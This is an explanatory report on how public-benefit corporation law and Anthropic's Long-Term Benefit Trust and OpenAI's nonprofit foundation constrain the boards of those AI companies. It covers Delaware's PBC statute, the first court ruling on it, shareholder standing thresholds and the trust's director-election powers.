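# Long-Term Benefit Trusts and public-benefit corporate structures at AI companies: how they constrain boards and what they can enforce

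## What is a public benefit corporation, and why have AI companies put another body above its board?

Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit, and its directors must weigh that benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Each company also has a second body, outside the control of ordinary investors, that picks some or all of the directors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by up to five trustees, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

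The arrangement is unusual for companies of this size, because people who invest on such a scale normally choose the board. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 and a private sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from the month before, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make Anthropic the most valuable PBC in the world.

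### Who runs an ordinary company

Most large US companies, including Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the usual rules for boards. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the company's founding document provides otherwise. In practice, the board leaves daily business to a chief executive. According to the State of Delaware, the board's tasks include setting long-term plans and hiring and firing executives. A few major transactions also need the shareholders' consent.

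Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty. A director who approves a deal without reading the papers may breach the duty of care, and one who steers a contract to a relative's firm may breach the duty of loyalty. Shareholders can sue directors for breaching either duty.

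In a 2023 explanation of its trust, Anthropic noted that directors often receive part of their pay in company stock and that only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue them. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether directors may still favour customers or the general public at shareholders' expense. Anthropic set that question aside because, in its view, all the main pressures on directors push them towards shareholders' financial interests, whatever the law permits.

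The charter, or certificate of incorporation, fixes these rights. It is a public filing that sets out a company's purpose, its share classes and their voting rights. A share class is a group of shares that all carry the same rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares, mostly for strategic business partners, that have the same financial rights but generally no vote. A charter can also give votes to shares that have no financial value, and Anthropic's trust depends on this arrangement.

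Investors in young technology companies usually have more control over the board than is typical. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms, which buy stakes in risky startups, insist on board seats to protect their money. A group of these firms often holds most of the votes. Through the board, they can influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it sells itself. If the company later struggles and needs more money, new investors may demand a new board as a condition of investing.

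### What PBC status leaves unchanged

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Until then, no Delaware statute had let directors treat the interests of people other than shareholders as ends in themselves, according to *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a guide by Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also advised Anthropic on its trust. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. The statute gives directors wide discretion in balancing these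 interests, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how they do it.

PBC status changes what directors must consider, but not who chooses them. Suppose the directors of a PBC delay a profitable product because they think it endangers the public. The law protects that decision, but investors who dislike it can replace the directors at the next election. The new board can weigh the same three interests and lawfully release the product. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have a reason not to delay it.

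Anthropic said it went beyond PBC status because that status gave the board legal room to consider the public but did not make directors answerable to anyone except shareholders, and did not align their incentives with the public's interests.

### A trust at Anthropic, a nonprofit at OpenAI

In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. The terms usually name beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set up the trust. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries and exists to pursue a goal. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted Anthropic's trust as the company's outside lawyers, explain its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's own. Only shareholders can elect directors, so the designers made the trust a shareholder. Its main asset is a special class of shares, Class T stock, which carries the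 right to elect and remove certain directors but no right to profits.

Anthropic justified such a body by pointing to externalities, which are costs (such as pollution) and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that protect them, but the general public cannot. So the more a company affects the public, the less likely shareholder control of its board is to serve the public's interests. Anthropic argued that AI's externalities could be larger than any before, from economic disruption and national security risks to threats to humanity, and that laws and social norms had not caught up. It therefore expected some of its decisions to have consequences that "reach far beyond Anthropic".

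The company did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business. It held that commercial success and public benefit mostly go together, because safety research needs advanced models and advanced models need money. The trust was for the rarer cases where the two conflict. One example the company gave was making sure that leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market.

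Externalities are a good reason to doubt that investors alone should choose an AI company's directors, but a weaker reason for having trustees choose directors instead. The public does not elect the trustees either. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees choose their successors. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and said in 2023 that it was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

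Anthropic added a trust to an existing company, whereas OpenAI began as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit dates to 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for research at a larger scale. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its mission. The question at OpenAI has therefore been whether the nonprofit would keep control of its growing business.

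In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a PBC that would run the business by itself, with the nonprofit limited to charitable work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, their states' chief legal officers, had standing to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October 2025 the two officials agreed not to oppose the restructuring, subject to a list of conditions.

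The chain of appointments at each company now runs as follows:

- Anthropic: the trustees → four of the seven directors; the shareholders → the other three; the full board → the chief executive.
- OpenAI: the OpenAI Foundation's board → every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business → the chief executive.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so they can decide who fills the three remaining board seats. At OpenAI, only the Foundation appoints directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by critics of the plan, notes that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

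The two bodies also have different financial interests. The trust's stock pays nothing, however well Anthropic does. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

### Choosing directors, vetoing a decision, and suing over one

Accounts of these structures often say a body is "in control" or can "hold the company to its mission". These phrases can refer to three different powers, and a body may have one without the others. Suppose a board is about to approve the release of an AI model that outsiders believe is dangerous.

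A body that chooses directors can replace them and hope that their successors decide differently, but this takes time and may come too late for the model in question. The power is also very broad, because whoever picks a majority of the board can influence everything it does, including its choice of chief executive. Much of the effect should come before anyone is replaced, because directors know they need the body's confidence. Anthropic relies on this, and it expected the board to keep making the important decisions, with a majority of directors answerable to the trust as well as to shareholders.

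The power to choose leaders can also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

A veto lets its holder stop a decision, such as a model release, without replacing any directors. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, has this kind of power. Under the conditions the Delaware Department of Justice announced, the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Class T stock, as Anthropic described it in 2023, gave the trust a right to notice of certain major corporate actions, which helps the trustees respond to those actions but does not let them block any. Stokel-Walker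 found that Anthropic's prospectus did not make it immediately clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

In a lawsuit, a judge decides whether the directors broke a legal duty, not whether they chose well. Only shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's duty to balance interests. Under the Delaware Code, directors do not owe members of the public a duty merely because those people have an interest in the company's public benefit. Someone who fears the company's AI model, or has been harmed by it, therefore cannot sue the directors for balancing interests badly, though they may have other claims against the company. Enforcement of the trust is similarly limited. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. At OpenAI, the attorneys general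 can also act, without owning shares, against the nonprofit's directors for neglecting its mission, and can hold OpenAI to the conditions it accepted in 2025.

### Timeline

- 2015: OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control.
- 2021: Anthropic writes a forerunner of its trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into an early investment agreement.
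- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the trust's design and names the first five trustees.
- November 17, 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns as chief executive by November 22.
- December 2024: OpenAI proposes a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control.
- May 5, 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control after all.
- October 28, 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring as a PBC under the OpenAI Foundation.
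- November 19, 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

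## What does public-benefit status require of directors, and who can enforce it?

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in eight short sections of the state's General Corporation Law, 361 to 368. Under section 361, the rest of that law also applies to PBCs unless one of these sections changes it. A PBC differs from other Delaware companies mainly in what its directors must aim for and in how hard it is to sue them over that duty.

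### Three interests and no ranking

Section 362 of the Delaware Code defines a public benefit broadly as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The charter must name at least one specific benefit. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance that benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects.

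The statute does not weight or rank these three interests, and it sets no minimum for any of them. Suppose Anthropic's directors have a finished model that would earn billions of dollars, but tests suggest that it could help a novice attack a power grid. The shareholders' financial interests favour release, at least in the short run, while the interests of the people an attack would harm favour delay. Anthropic's stated public benefit could support either choice, since the company regards commercial success as part of how it pursues its mission. The directors could release the model, hold it back or release a weakened version, and a court could accept any of these decisions as a balance of the three interests.

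A charter can be stricter than the statute. OpenAI's, for example, requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

### Why courts will rarely overturn a balancing decision

Under section 365(b), a director who makes a balancing decision satisfies the duties owed to the company and its shareholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is a safe harbour, meaning that a director who meets the conditions cannot lose a claim that the decision breached those duties. To defeat the last condition, a shareholder has to show that no sensible person would approve the decision, so a director can meet it even if most sensible people would disagree.

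Courts had no occasion to apply the test for thirteen years. There was no direct case law on PBCs until July 29, 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. (Amy Simmerman was one of the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust.) That day, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Nathan Cook, a judge on the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, dismissed a suit over a rescue deal at MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

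MPower needed cash at the start of 2025 to meet the terms of its debts. Two funds that had already lent it about $109 million offered more money in a deal that would also turn their existing loans into shares. Their combined stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. The deal priced the shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round in 2021. The board gave the decision to three directors with no personal interest in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and approved the funds' deal. Shareholders with more than half the stock had asked for a vote but did not get one.

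At an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must try to get the best price for shareholders, a rule that lawyers call *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook held that the directors of a PBC have no such duty, because a single-minded search for the highest price would contradict the balancing requirement. The judge then applied the safe harbour:

- **Disinterested:** the shareholders conceded that the three directors were.
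- **Informed:** the shareholders complained that the directors had not searched the market thoroughly. Cook answered that this concerned only the shareholders' own financial interests. Their complaint contained nothing about whether the directors had informed themselves about the students or the company's mission.
- **Sound judgment:** Cook read this condition as the old legal test for waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. MPower got money it urgently needed.

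The plaintiffs held nearly 30% of MPower's stock, and they lost before the court heard any evidence. They had argued that nothing in the record showed that the directors had balanced anything. Cook replied that the plaintiffs had to allege facts showing a failure to balance, and that the lack of any sign of balancing in the record was not enough.

The same reasoning would apply to the power-grid example. If Anthropic's directors read the safety team's report, considered the people at risk, had no personal interest in the outcome and released the model for the revenue, a shareholder would have to argue that the company got essentially nothing in return. An investor who sued because the directors held the model back would face the same test.

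Investors who press for a decision also gain some protection. The MPower shareholders had sued the two funds for helping the directors breach their duties. That claim failed along with the main one because the safe harbour treats the directors' duties as satisfied, so the funds had no breach to assist.

Cook left open whether courts should look harder at PBC directors who sell control, by asking whether they balanced the interests reasonably. This first ruling on PBC directors' duties also offers little guidance on how a court would treat a neglected mission, because the plaintiffs wanted a better deal for shareholders, not more help for students. The court did not have to address the opposite claim, that directors gave the public benefit too little weight, which someone worried about an AI company would want to bring.

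### What a successful plaintiff could win

Even a shareholder who got past the safe harbour would probably collect no money from the directors. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most charters do. The exemption does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so plaintiffs usually try to prove one of those. But under section 365(c), a failure to meet the balancing requirement counts as neither, unless the charter provides otherwise or there is a conflict of interest. The same rule applies under section 145, which governs when a company may pay its directors' legal costs.

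Cook suggested that a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors never tried to balance the three interests. But even then, section 365(c) seems to rule out damages if the directors have no conflict of interest. Cook did not decide whether it does, because the MPower directors had not relied on the section.

Section 365(c) also narrows what counts as a conflict of interest. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict, unless it would at an ordinary company. A director with a fortune in Anthropic shares could therefore vote to release a lucrative model and still count as disinterested.

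The limits in section 102(b)(7) apply only to money damages, so a court could still in principle order directors to stop, but it may act too slowly. The MPower shareholders sued in August 2025 and asked for a fast hearing. The court refused two weeks later and ruled almost a year after they sued. An AI company can develop and release several models in that time.

### Who can sue

Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary of its work, but being a member of the public or a user of the company's products does not give anyone the right to sue over the balancing requirement. The PBC sections also give no public official a role in enforcement. The attorneys general's powers over OpenAI come from its nonprofit and from the conditions OpenAI accepted.

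That leaves shareholders, and only those with enough stock. Investors usually challenge a board through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. At an ordinary company the law sets no minimum holding for this, as the open casebook H2O points out, so someone with a single share can do it. Section 367 sets a minimum for any suit over balancing at a PBC:

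- At an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares.
- At a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less.

For a listed company worth more than $100 million, plaintiffs need a $2 million stake, because that is less than 2% of the shares. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). At that price, plaintiffs would need 24,097 shares between them. Had Anthropic stayed private at the same valuation, they would have needed about 361 million shares, worth $30 billion, or 15,000 times as much.

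The dollar figure applies on the day the plaintiffs file, so the number of shares they need depends on the share price. The table shows how that number would change if Anthropic's share price halved or doubled from the offer price.

| Share price | Value of the company | Shares needed if listed | Shares needed if unlisted | Value of the unlisted stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | $750 billion | 48,193 | about 361 million | $15 billion |
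| $83 | $1.5 trillion | 24,097 | about 361 million | $30 billion |
| $166 | $3 trillion | 12,049 | about 361 million | $60 billion |

Shareholders can pool their stock to qualify to sue. A hundred people with 241 shares each, bought for about $20,000 per person at the offer price, would have enough. A campaign group could therefore buy enough stock to sue, but it usually could not bring a derivative suit over a decision made before it bought its shares. Section 367 keeps the normal conditions for such suits, including that the plaintiff owned stock at the time of the decision.

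OpenAI was unlisted when it completed its restructuring, and 2% of the company was worth about $10 billion, based on the value of the Foundation's stake at the time. Few investors other than the Foundation could have met the 2% threshold alone, and the Foundation has less need to sue directors because it can replace them.

Anthropic's trust, by contrast, holds a single share of Class T stock, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. One share is far less than 2% of the company, and it has no obvious market value because it pays nothing and the trust cannot sell it. Under the wording of section 367, then, the trust could not sue Anthropic's directors for balancing interests badly based on that share, and would have to replace them instead.

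### What shareholders get to see

A shareholder with enough stock still needs evidence. Section 366 of the Delaware Code provides some. At least once every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement has to include:

- the objectives that the board has set;
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
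- objective facts, based on those standards, about whether the company met its objectives;
- an assessment of its success.

The board chooses the objectives and how to measure progress toward them. For example, an AI company could measure responsible development by the number of safety tests it ran, without reporting how many releases it delayed because of them. The statute does not require the company to publish its statements or have them audited by an outside party, but the charter or bylaws can require both, as well as more frequent statements.

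Shareholders can also ask to inspect a company's internal records under section 220 of the general company law. The MPower plaintiffs had not done so, and Cook counted this against them when they complained that they had no record to work from. A better-prepared plaintiff might get the board minutes before suing and check whether they mention the public benefit.

Stock market rules may in practice lead to more disclosure than section 366 does. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that listing would bring out much more information about Anthropic, because securities law requires it and investors will keep asking questions. Those disclosures, though, mainly cover what matters to prospective investors.

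### What the 2020 amendments changed

Delaware amended its PBC law in July 2020, making the status much easier to drop. Section 363 had required a two-thirds shareholder vote to turn a PBC into an ordinary company. A PBC guide hosted by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) has an appendix on when that rule applied. The section now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits, and dropping PBC status follows the usual rule for charter amendments: the board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it. Blocking the change now takes half of the votes, up from just over a third before 2020.

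The same simple majority is enough to become a PBC. Delaware's original PBC law gave shareholders who opposed the conversion appraisal rights, which let them demand that the company buy their stock at a fair value set by a court. The 2020 amendments also removed this special right. Conversion became cheaper and less risky, and in early 2021 the software company Veeva Systems became the first listed company to convert to a PBC.

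Two further changes favoured directors. The protection from damages in section 365(c), which companies previously had to write into their charters, became the default. The minimum stake that shareholders need to sue under section 367 once applied only to derivative suits, but now applies to every suit over directors' duty to balance interests.

Unless Anthropic's charter requires a larger majority, the co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote is enough for shareholders to approve dropping PBC status. The board would have to propose the change first, so directors elected by the trust could refuse. The statute offers little other protection if the board and a majority of voters agree to give up the status.

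### What directors must do and what they may do

PBC status requires Anthropic's directors to weigh the public benefit, but they may still decide in favour of profit. News coverage often presents the status as an obligation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes Anthropic as "required to balance" shareholders' interests with responsible AI, and Anthropic uses the same three words in its prospectus. The wording is accurate, but a reader could easily misread it as meaning that the law will make Anthropic put safety first.

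Lawyers tend to be more careful about the difference. Morley and colleagues, who advised Anthropic, wrote that the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue both profit and its mission. After the MPower ruling, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. The duty to balance is hard to enforce, for the reasons above, but directors can reliably use their permission to balance as a defence.

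Gadinis illustrated that defence to Ortutay with Elon Musk's 2022 offer to buy Twitter, which was far above what the board's advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis said that refusing the offer would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had believed Musk would be a bad steward of public debate. A PBC's directors could have given that worry some weight. Cook's ruling now supports this reading, at least in Delaware's trial court.

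### Does the status change how companies behave?

From the start, supporters saw the public-benefit form as the framework for a reformed capitalism, while critics thought it was at best a way for companies to look greener than they were (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021, *The Future or Fancy?*).

Fisch and Solomon (2021) concluded in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* that a listed PBC would probably operate no differently from any other listed company. They compared the statute with ordinary company law and read the charters of the most economically significant PBCs. Shareholders still elect the board and can still sell their stock if profits disappoint, so a PBC is only as committed to its purpose as its shareholders are. Directors are harder to sue than at an ordinary company because shareholders need a minimum stake to bring a claim. Most of the purposes in the charters were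 too vague to enforce, or even to help an outsider judge whether the company was keeping to them.

Fisch and Solomon's point about vagueness applies well to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's commitment to "the long-term benefit of humanity" and OpenAI's promise that artificial general intelligence will benefit everyone are both too vague to show which decisions would violate them. Fisch and Solomon suggest that the law could require a purpose specific enough to assess and set real limits on converting back to an ordinary company. For instance, an AI company's charter could forbid the release of any model that had not passed a named set of outside tests, and a shareholder could then at least check whether the company had complied.

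The argument about shareholder control applies less well to Anthropic and OpenAI. It concerns companies whose shareholders elect the whole board, and both companies have given that power, or much of it, to another body. One of its main examples is Etsy, the online marketplace, which planned to become a PBC but missed its earnings targets and dropped the plan under pressure from activist investors. This is good evidence that investors can push a social mission aside. But Etsy had not yet become a PBC, so the episode cannot show how much the status would have protected its directors.

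The usual reply to the sceptics is that legal cover is valuable even if nobody can force directors to use it. The book chapter *What about the Benefit Corporation?* describes the purpose of PBC statutes as letting a for-profit company pursue wider aims without breaking the rule that directors must maximise value for shareholders. This cover matters less in everyday business, where courts already defer to the directors of ordinary companies, who can usually defend a cautious choice as good for shareholders in the long run. An Anthropic board that delayed a model for six months could argue that a disaster would ruin the company, and would probably win with or without PBC status. The cover matters more when the company is for sale, or when directors cannot honestly claim that caution will pay.

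Others defend the form for its effect inside a company. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that companies that take their disclosure duties seriously get a regular chance to review and improve their decisions, and that committing to the form helps build a culture around its values. This is plausible, but it depends on managers who already want the form to work. Wells (2026) raises a related doubt in *Changing Corporate Purpose*, calling the benefit corporation a "puzzling innovation" because it is unclear how the law's commands relate to what managers actually do.

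The legal protection that public-benefit status provides helps only directors who want to put the mission first and fear a lawsuit. Ordinary investors have little reason to elect such directors, but trustees or a nonprofit might elect them. Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, but they accept that fiduciary duties do not stop the people guarding the mission at either company from placing it above profit. If Anthropic were an ordinary Delaware company, the trust could still elect the same directors, but in a sale of the company those directors would have to seek the best price, whoever the buyer was.

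## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The charter also protects the trust's stock against some changes. Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain major transactions and answer their reasonable requests for information. The trustees do not manage the company, and by outsiders' reading, the charter gives them no direct veto over model releases.

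Some details of how the Trust works are in contracts that Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. The most important is the trust agreement, which sets the rules for the trustees. Outsiders rely mainly on successive versions of the charter and on descriptions by the company and its lawyers.

### A trust without beneficiaries

The trust is a noncharitable purpose trust under Delaware law. Beneficiaries can sue the trustees of an ordinary trust, and a state attorney general can usually sue the trustees of a charitable trust on the public's behalf. A noncharitable purpose trust has neither safeguard, so the trust agreement has to name who can enforce it. It names Anthropic and certain long-standing shareholders.

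AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 reading of the charter, raises the concern that this arrangement might give the company or its shareholders an easy way to subvert the trust. That probably overstates the danger, because a right to enforce the trust's terms should matter only if the trustees break them. Nobody on the list represents the public, which is a more lasting problem.

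Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the same three interests its directors must weigh. The trust is noncharitable probably because those interests include shareholders', and a charity could not have investors' returns among its aims.

It also means the trustees have no duty to put safety first. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees and the directors they elect never have to ignore investors' interests, and could always favour those interests. If the board voted to release a risky but lucrative model, the trustees could replace a director with someone more cautious without breaking the trust's terms, but keeping that director would not obviously break them either.

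### How trustees get and keep their places

The trust has up to five voting trustees, who make its decisions. A Delaware trust company also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the trust under Delaware's laws and courts.

Anthropic's board spent a year searching for the first five trustees, looking for people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust's terms are meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The serving trustees elect new ones, and although they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, the trustees make the final choice. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way the directors of a nonprofit hospital choose their successors.

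Trustees serve one-year terms. The designers wanted them to re-evaluate one another often, and a short term makes it easy to drop a trustee who misses meetings or has lost interest, though it could also make it easy to drop one who keeps raising awkward questions. The company has no vote, but it can make its views known whenever a seat comes up. Fried and Reiter object that trustees chosen this way are "agents without principals", since no outside group can replace them if they do the job badly.

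None of the directors the trust had elected by spring 2026 was also a trustee, whereas OpenAI's two boards largely overlap. Anthropic's trustees are therefore less involved in the company's business than the directors they elect, and they depend on those directors and the company for information.

### From one seat to four

The trust's 2021 precursor was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers and academics look for weaknesses in the design. When it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock. It also added a board seat for investors in that and later rounds.

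The trust gained its seats in stages. Anthropic said it wanted room to correct an experimental structure. It also thought that a young company often works best with few parties to consult, while a mature one has larger effects on society and needs more checks. The second and third seats were each due by a set date, or earlier if Anthropic reached a funding target.

| Seats the trust could fill | Latest date | Earlier trigger | When the right took effect |
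|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 2023 | None | 2023 |
| Two of five | May 2026 | $5 billion raised | July 2024 |
| Three of five | May 2027 | $6 billion raised | November 2024 |
| Four of seven | None | Board grew by two seats | By April 2026 |

Under the charter, the trust could fill the third seat eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. That right took effect in November 2024, so the board must have made the determination around March of that year. The trust gained its majority two and a half years before the deadline because Anthropic raised money faster than the schedule required.

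When the board grew to seven, the trust gained one of the two new seats. Under the September 2026 charter, common stockholders elected two of the other three directors, and holders of certain preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected the third. These rules applied just before the listing, when the co-founders' special share changed who controls the seats that the trust does not fill.

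### The limits of a one-vote majority

With four of seven seats, the trust's appointees lose a vote if just one of them sides with the other three directors. The trustees cannot tell their appointees how to vote, because directors have to use their own judgment. Fried and Reiter expect the trustees' preferences to sway these directors anyway, since the trustees decide whether the directors keep their seats.

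The trustees can apparently remove a Class T director at any time, with or without a reason. Two unpublished contracts might restrict this power. One is the trust agreement, which Fried and Reiter note could limit removals. The other is a voting agreement, a contract in which shareholders promise to vote in certain ways. The September 2026 charter implies that the trust has joined one, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Startups often use such agreements to settle in advance who will sit on the board. When the post appeared, it was not public whether this one commits the trustees to particular directors or kinds of directors.

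A vacancy can also leave the trust's directors without a majority of the directors actually serving. Anthropic's prospectus describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which counts all seats, including vacant ones. In early October 2026, according to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders.

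The charter gives the chief executive a second vote to break ties, provided that they are a director and have no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was one of the three directors elected by other shareholders. Had those three voted against the other three directors over a model release, Amodei's side would have won by four votes to three. On a motion to dismiss him, the conflict of interest would presumably rule out the second vote, but he would stay because a tied motion fails. The trustees could restore their majority at any time by filling the seat.

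### What protects the trust's seats

Without a limit on board size, the company could dilute the trust's right to elect four directors by adding seats. The charter therefore requires the trust's consent for any change in the number of directors, except an increase in which the trust elects at least half of the new ones. The growth from five seats to seven met this exception. If the board added two more seats on the same terms, the trust would elect five of nine directors, and after another two it would elect six of eleven. Its share would keep shrinking towards half but would always stay above it.

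The charter also makes the Class T stock hard to alter. AI Lab Watch found that the 2024 version required the approval of at least 75% of the board, as well as a large shareholder vote, to change the article on Class T stock. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have to agree. The September 2026 charter allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock only if the trust consents. Anthropic merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one that month. This did not reduce the trust's power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class as a whole.

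These protections stop the board from diluting the trust's power through the charter. Under a separate shareholder override, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The protections may not stop this, because the override is not in the September 2026 charter. It is presumably in the trust agreement.

### The 61% rule

For a time, even all four Class T directors voting together could not pass every decision. By March 2025, Anthropic had added a rule to its charter that was not in the September 2023 version. For matters listed in a separate contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, the board might need either of two things:

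- the vote of the director elected by the preferred shareholders; or
- the votes of at least 61% of the directors then serving.

The trust's majority fell short of 61% on a board of either size, because three directors out of five make up 60% and four out of seven make up 57%. On a board of seven, reaching 61% took five directors, so the trust's four needed at least one of the other three to join them.

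Under the rule, approval depended on which directors formed the majority. If the contract listed the replacement of the chief executive, for example, four votes from the Class T directors alone would not have been enough. The three other directors and one Class T director could have approved it, because that group included the preferred shareholders' choice. The Class T directors, elected by the trust, could still block a decision by voting together, since the other three could not form a majority without them.

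How much this rule mattered depends on the list in the Investors' Rights Agreement, which was not public. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that the rule could in theory prevent the trust's directors from carrying out any major decision on their own, leaving them only the power to block decisions. Alternatively, the list might have covered only a few routine protections for investors.

The September 2026 charter no longer contains the rule, according to loops. Fried and Reiter's account, which treats the rule as one of the main limits on the trust, is therefore out of date on this point. The preferred shareholders' director still has some influence. If that director does not approve certain issues of new stock, terms protecting existing investors against dilution take effect, and loops thinks the Investors' Rights Agreement probably gives the director other powers.

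### Notice, information and money

Fried and Reiter say the notice period for major transactions is five days. In the 2024 charter, one trigger was a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the company's total voting power. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a 2% threshold, but said it did not know how much trouble that would cause. With the higher threshold, a buyer could build up a good deal of influence through smaller purchases without triggering any notice.

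The September 2026 charter also requires Anthropic to notify the trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. A transfer is probably different from an ordinary release, in which the company sells access to a model but keeps the model itself. If so, this provision would require notice before Anthropic hands Claude's underlying files to another company, but not before it puts a new version of Claude on sale.

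The trustees cannot block a transaction themselves, so they would have to use the notice period to contact their directors or replace them. Five days is enough time for a phone call and perhaps an emergency meeting, but very little time to find new directors who understand the company.

The right to information is broader. Under an agreement with the company, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues give two examples of grounds on which Anthropic can refuse:

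- to keep customers' information confidential;
- to avoid clearly unreasonable expense or effort that manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust.

A request for the results of safety tests on an unreleased model should easily qualify. Anthropic could probably refuse to hand over a bank's conversations with Claude, even if the trustees suspected dangerous behaviour in them. A request for months of new testing that delayed a product would be a harder case between these two. The lawyers' summary does not explain who would settle a dispute over such a request.

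The trust needs financial help from Anthropic because its stock brings in no income. Fried and Reiter understand that the company gives the trust a modest amount to cover its expenses. Trustees who wanted their own engineers or lawyers to check the company's claims would therefore have to ask Anthropic for the resources or find the money elsewhere.

### Can the trust veto a change to the public benefit?

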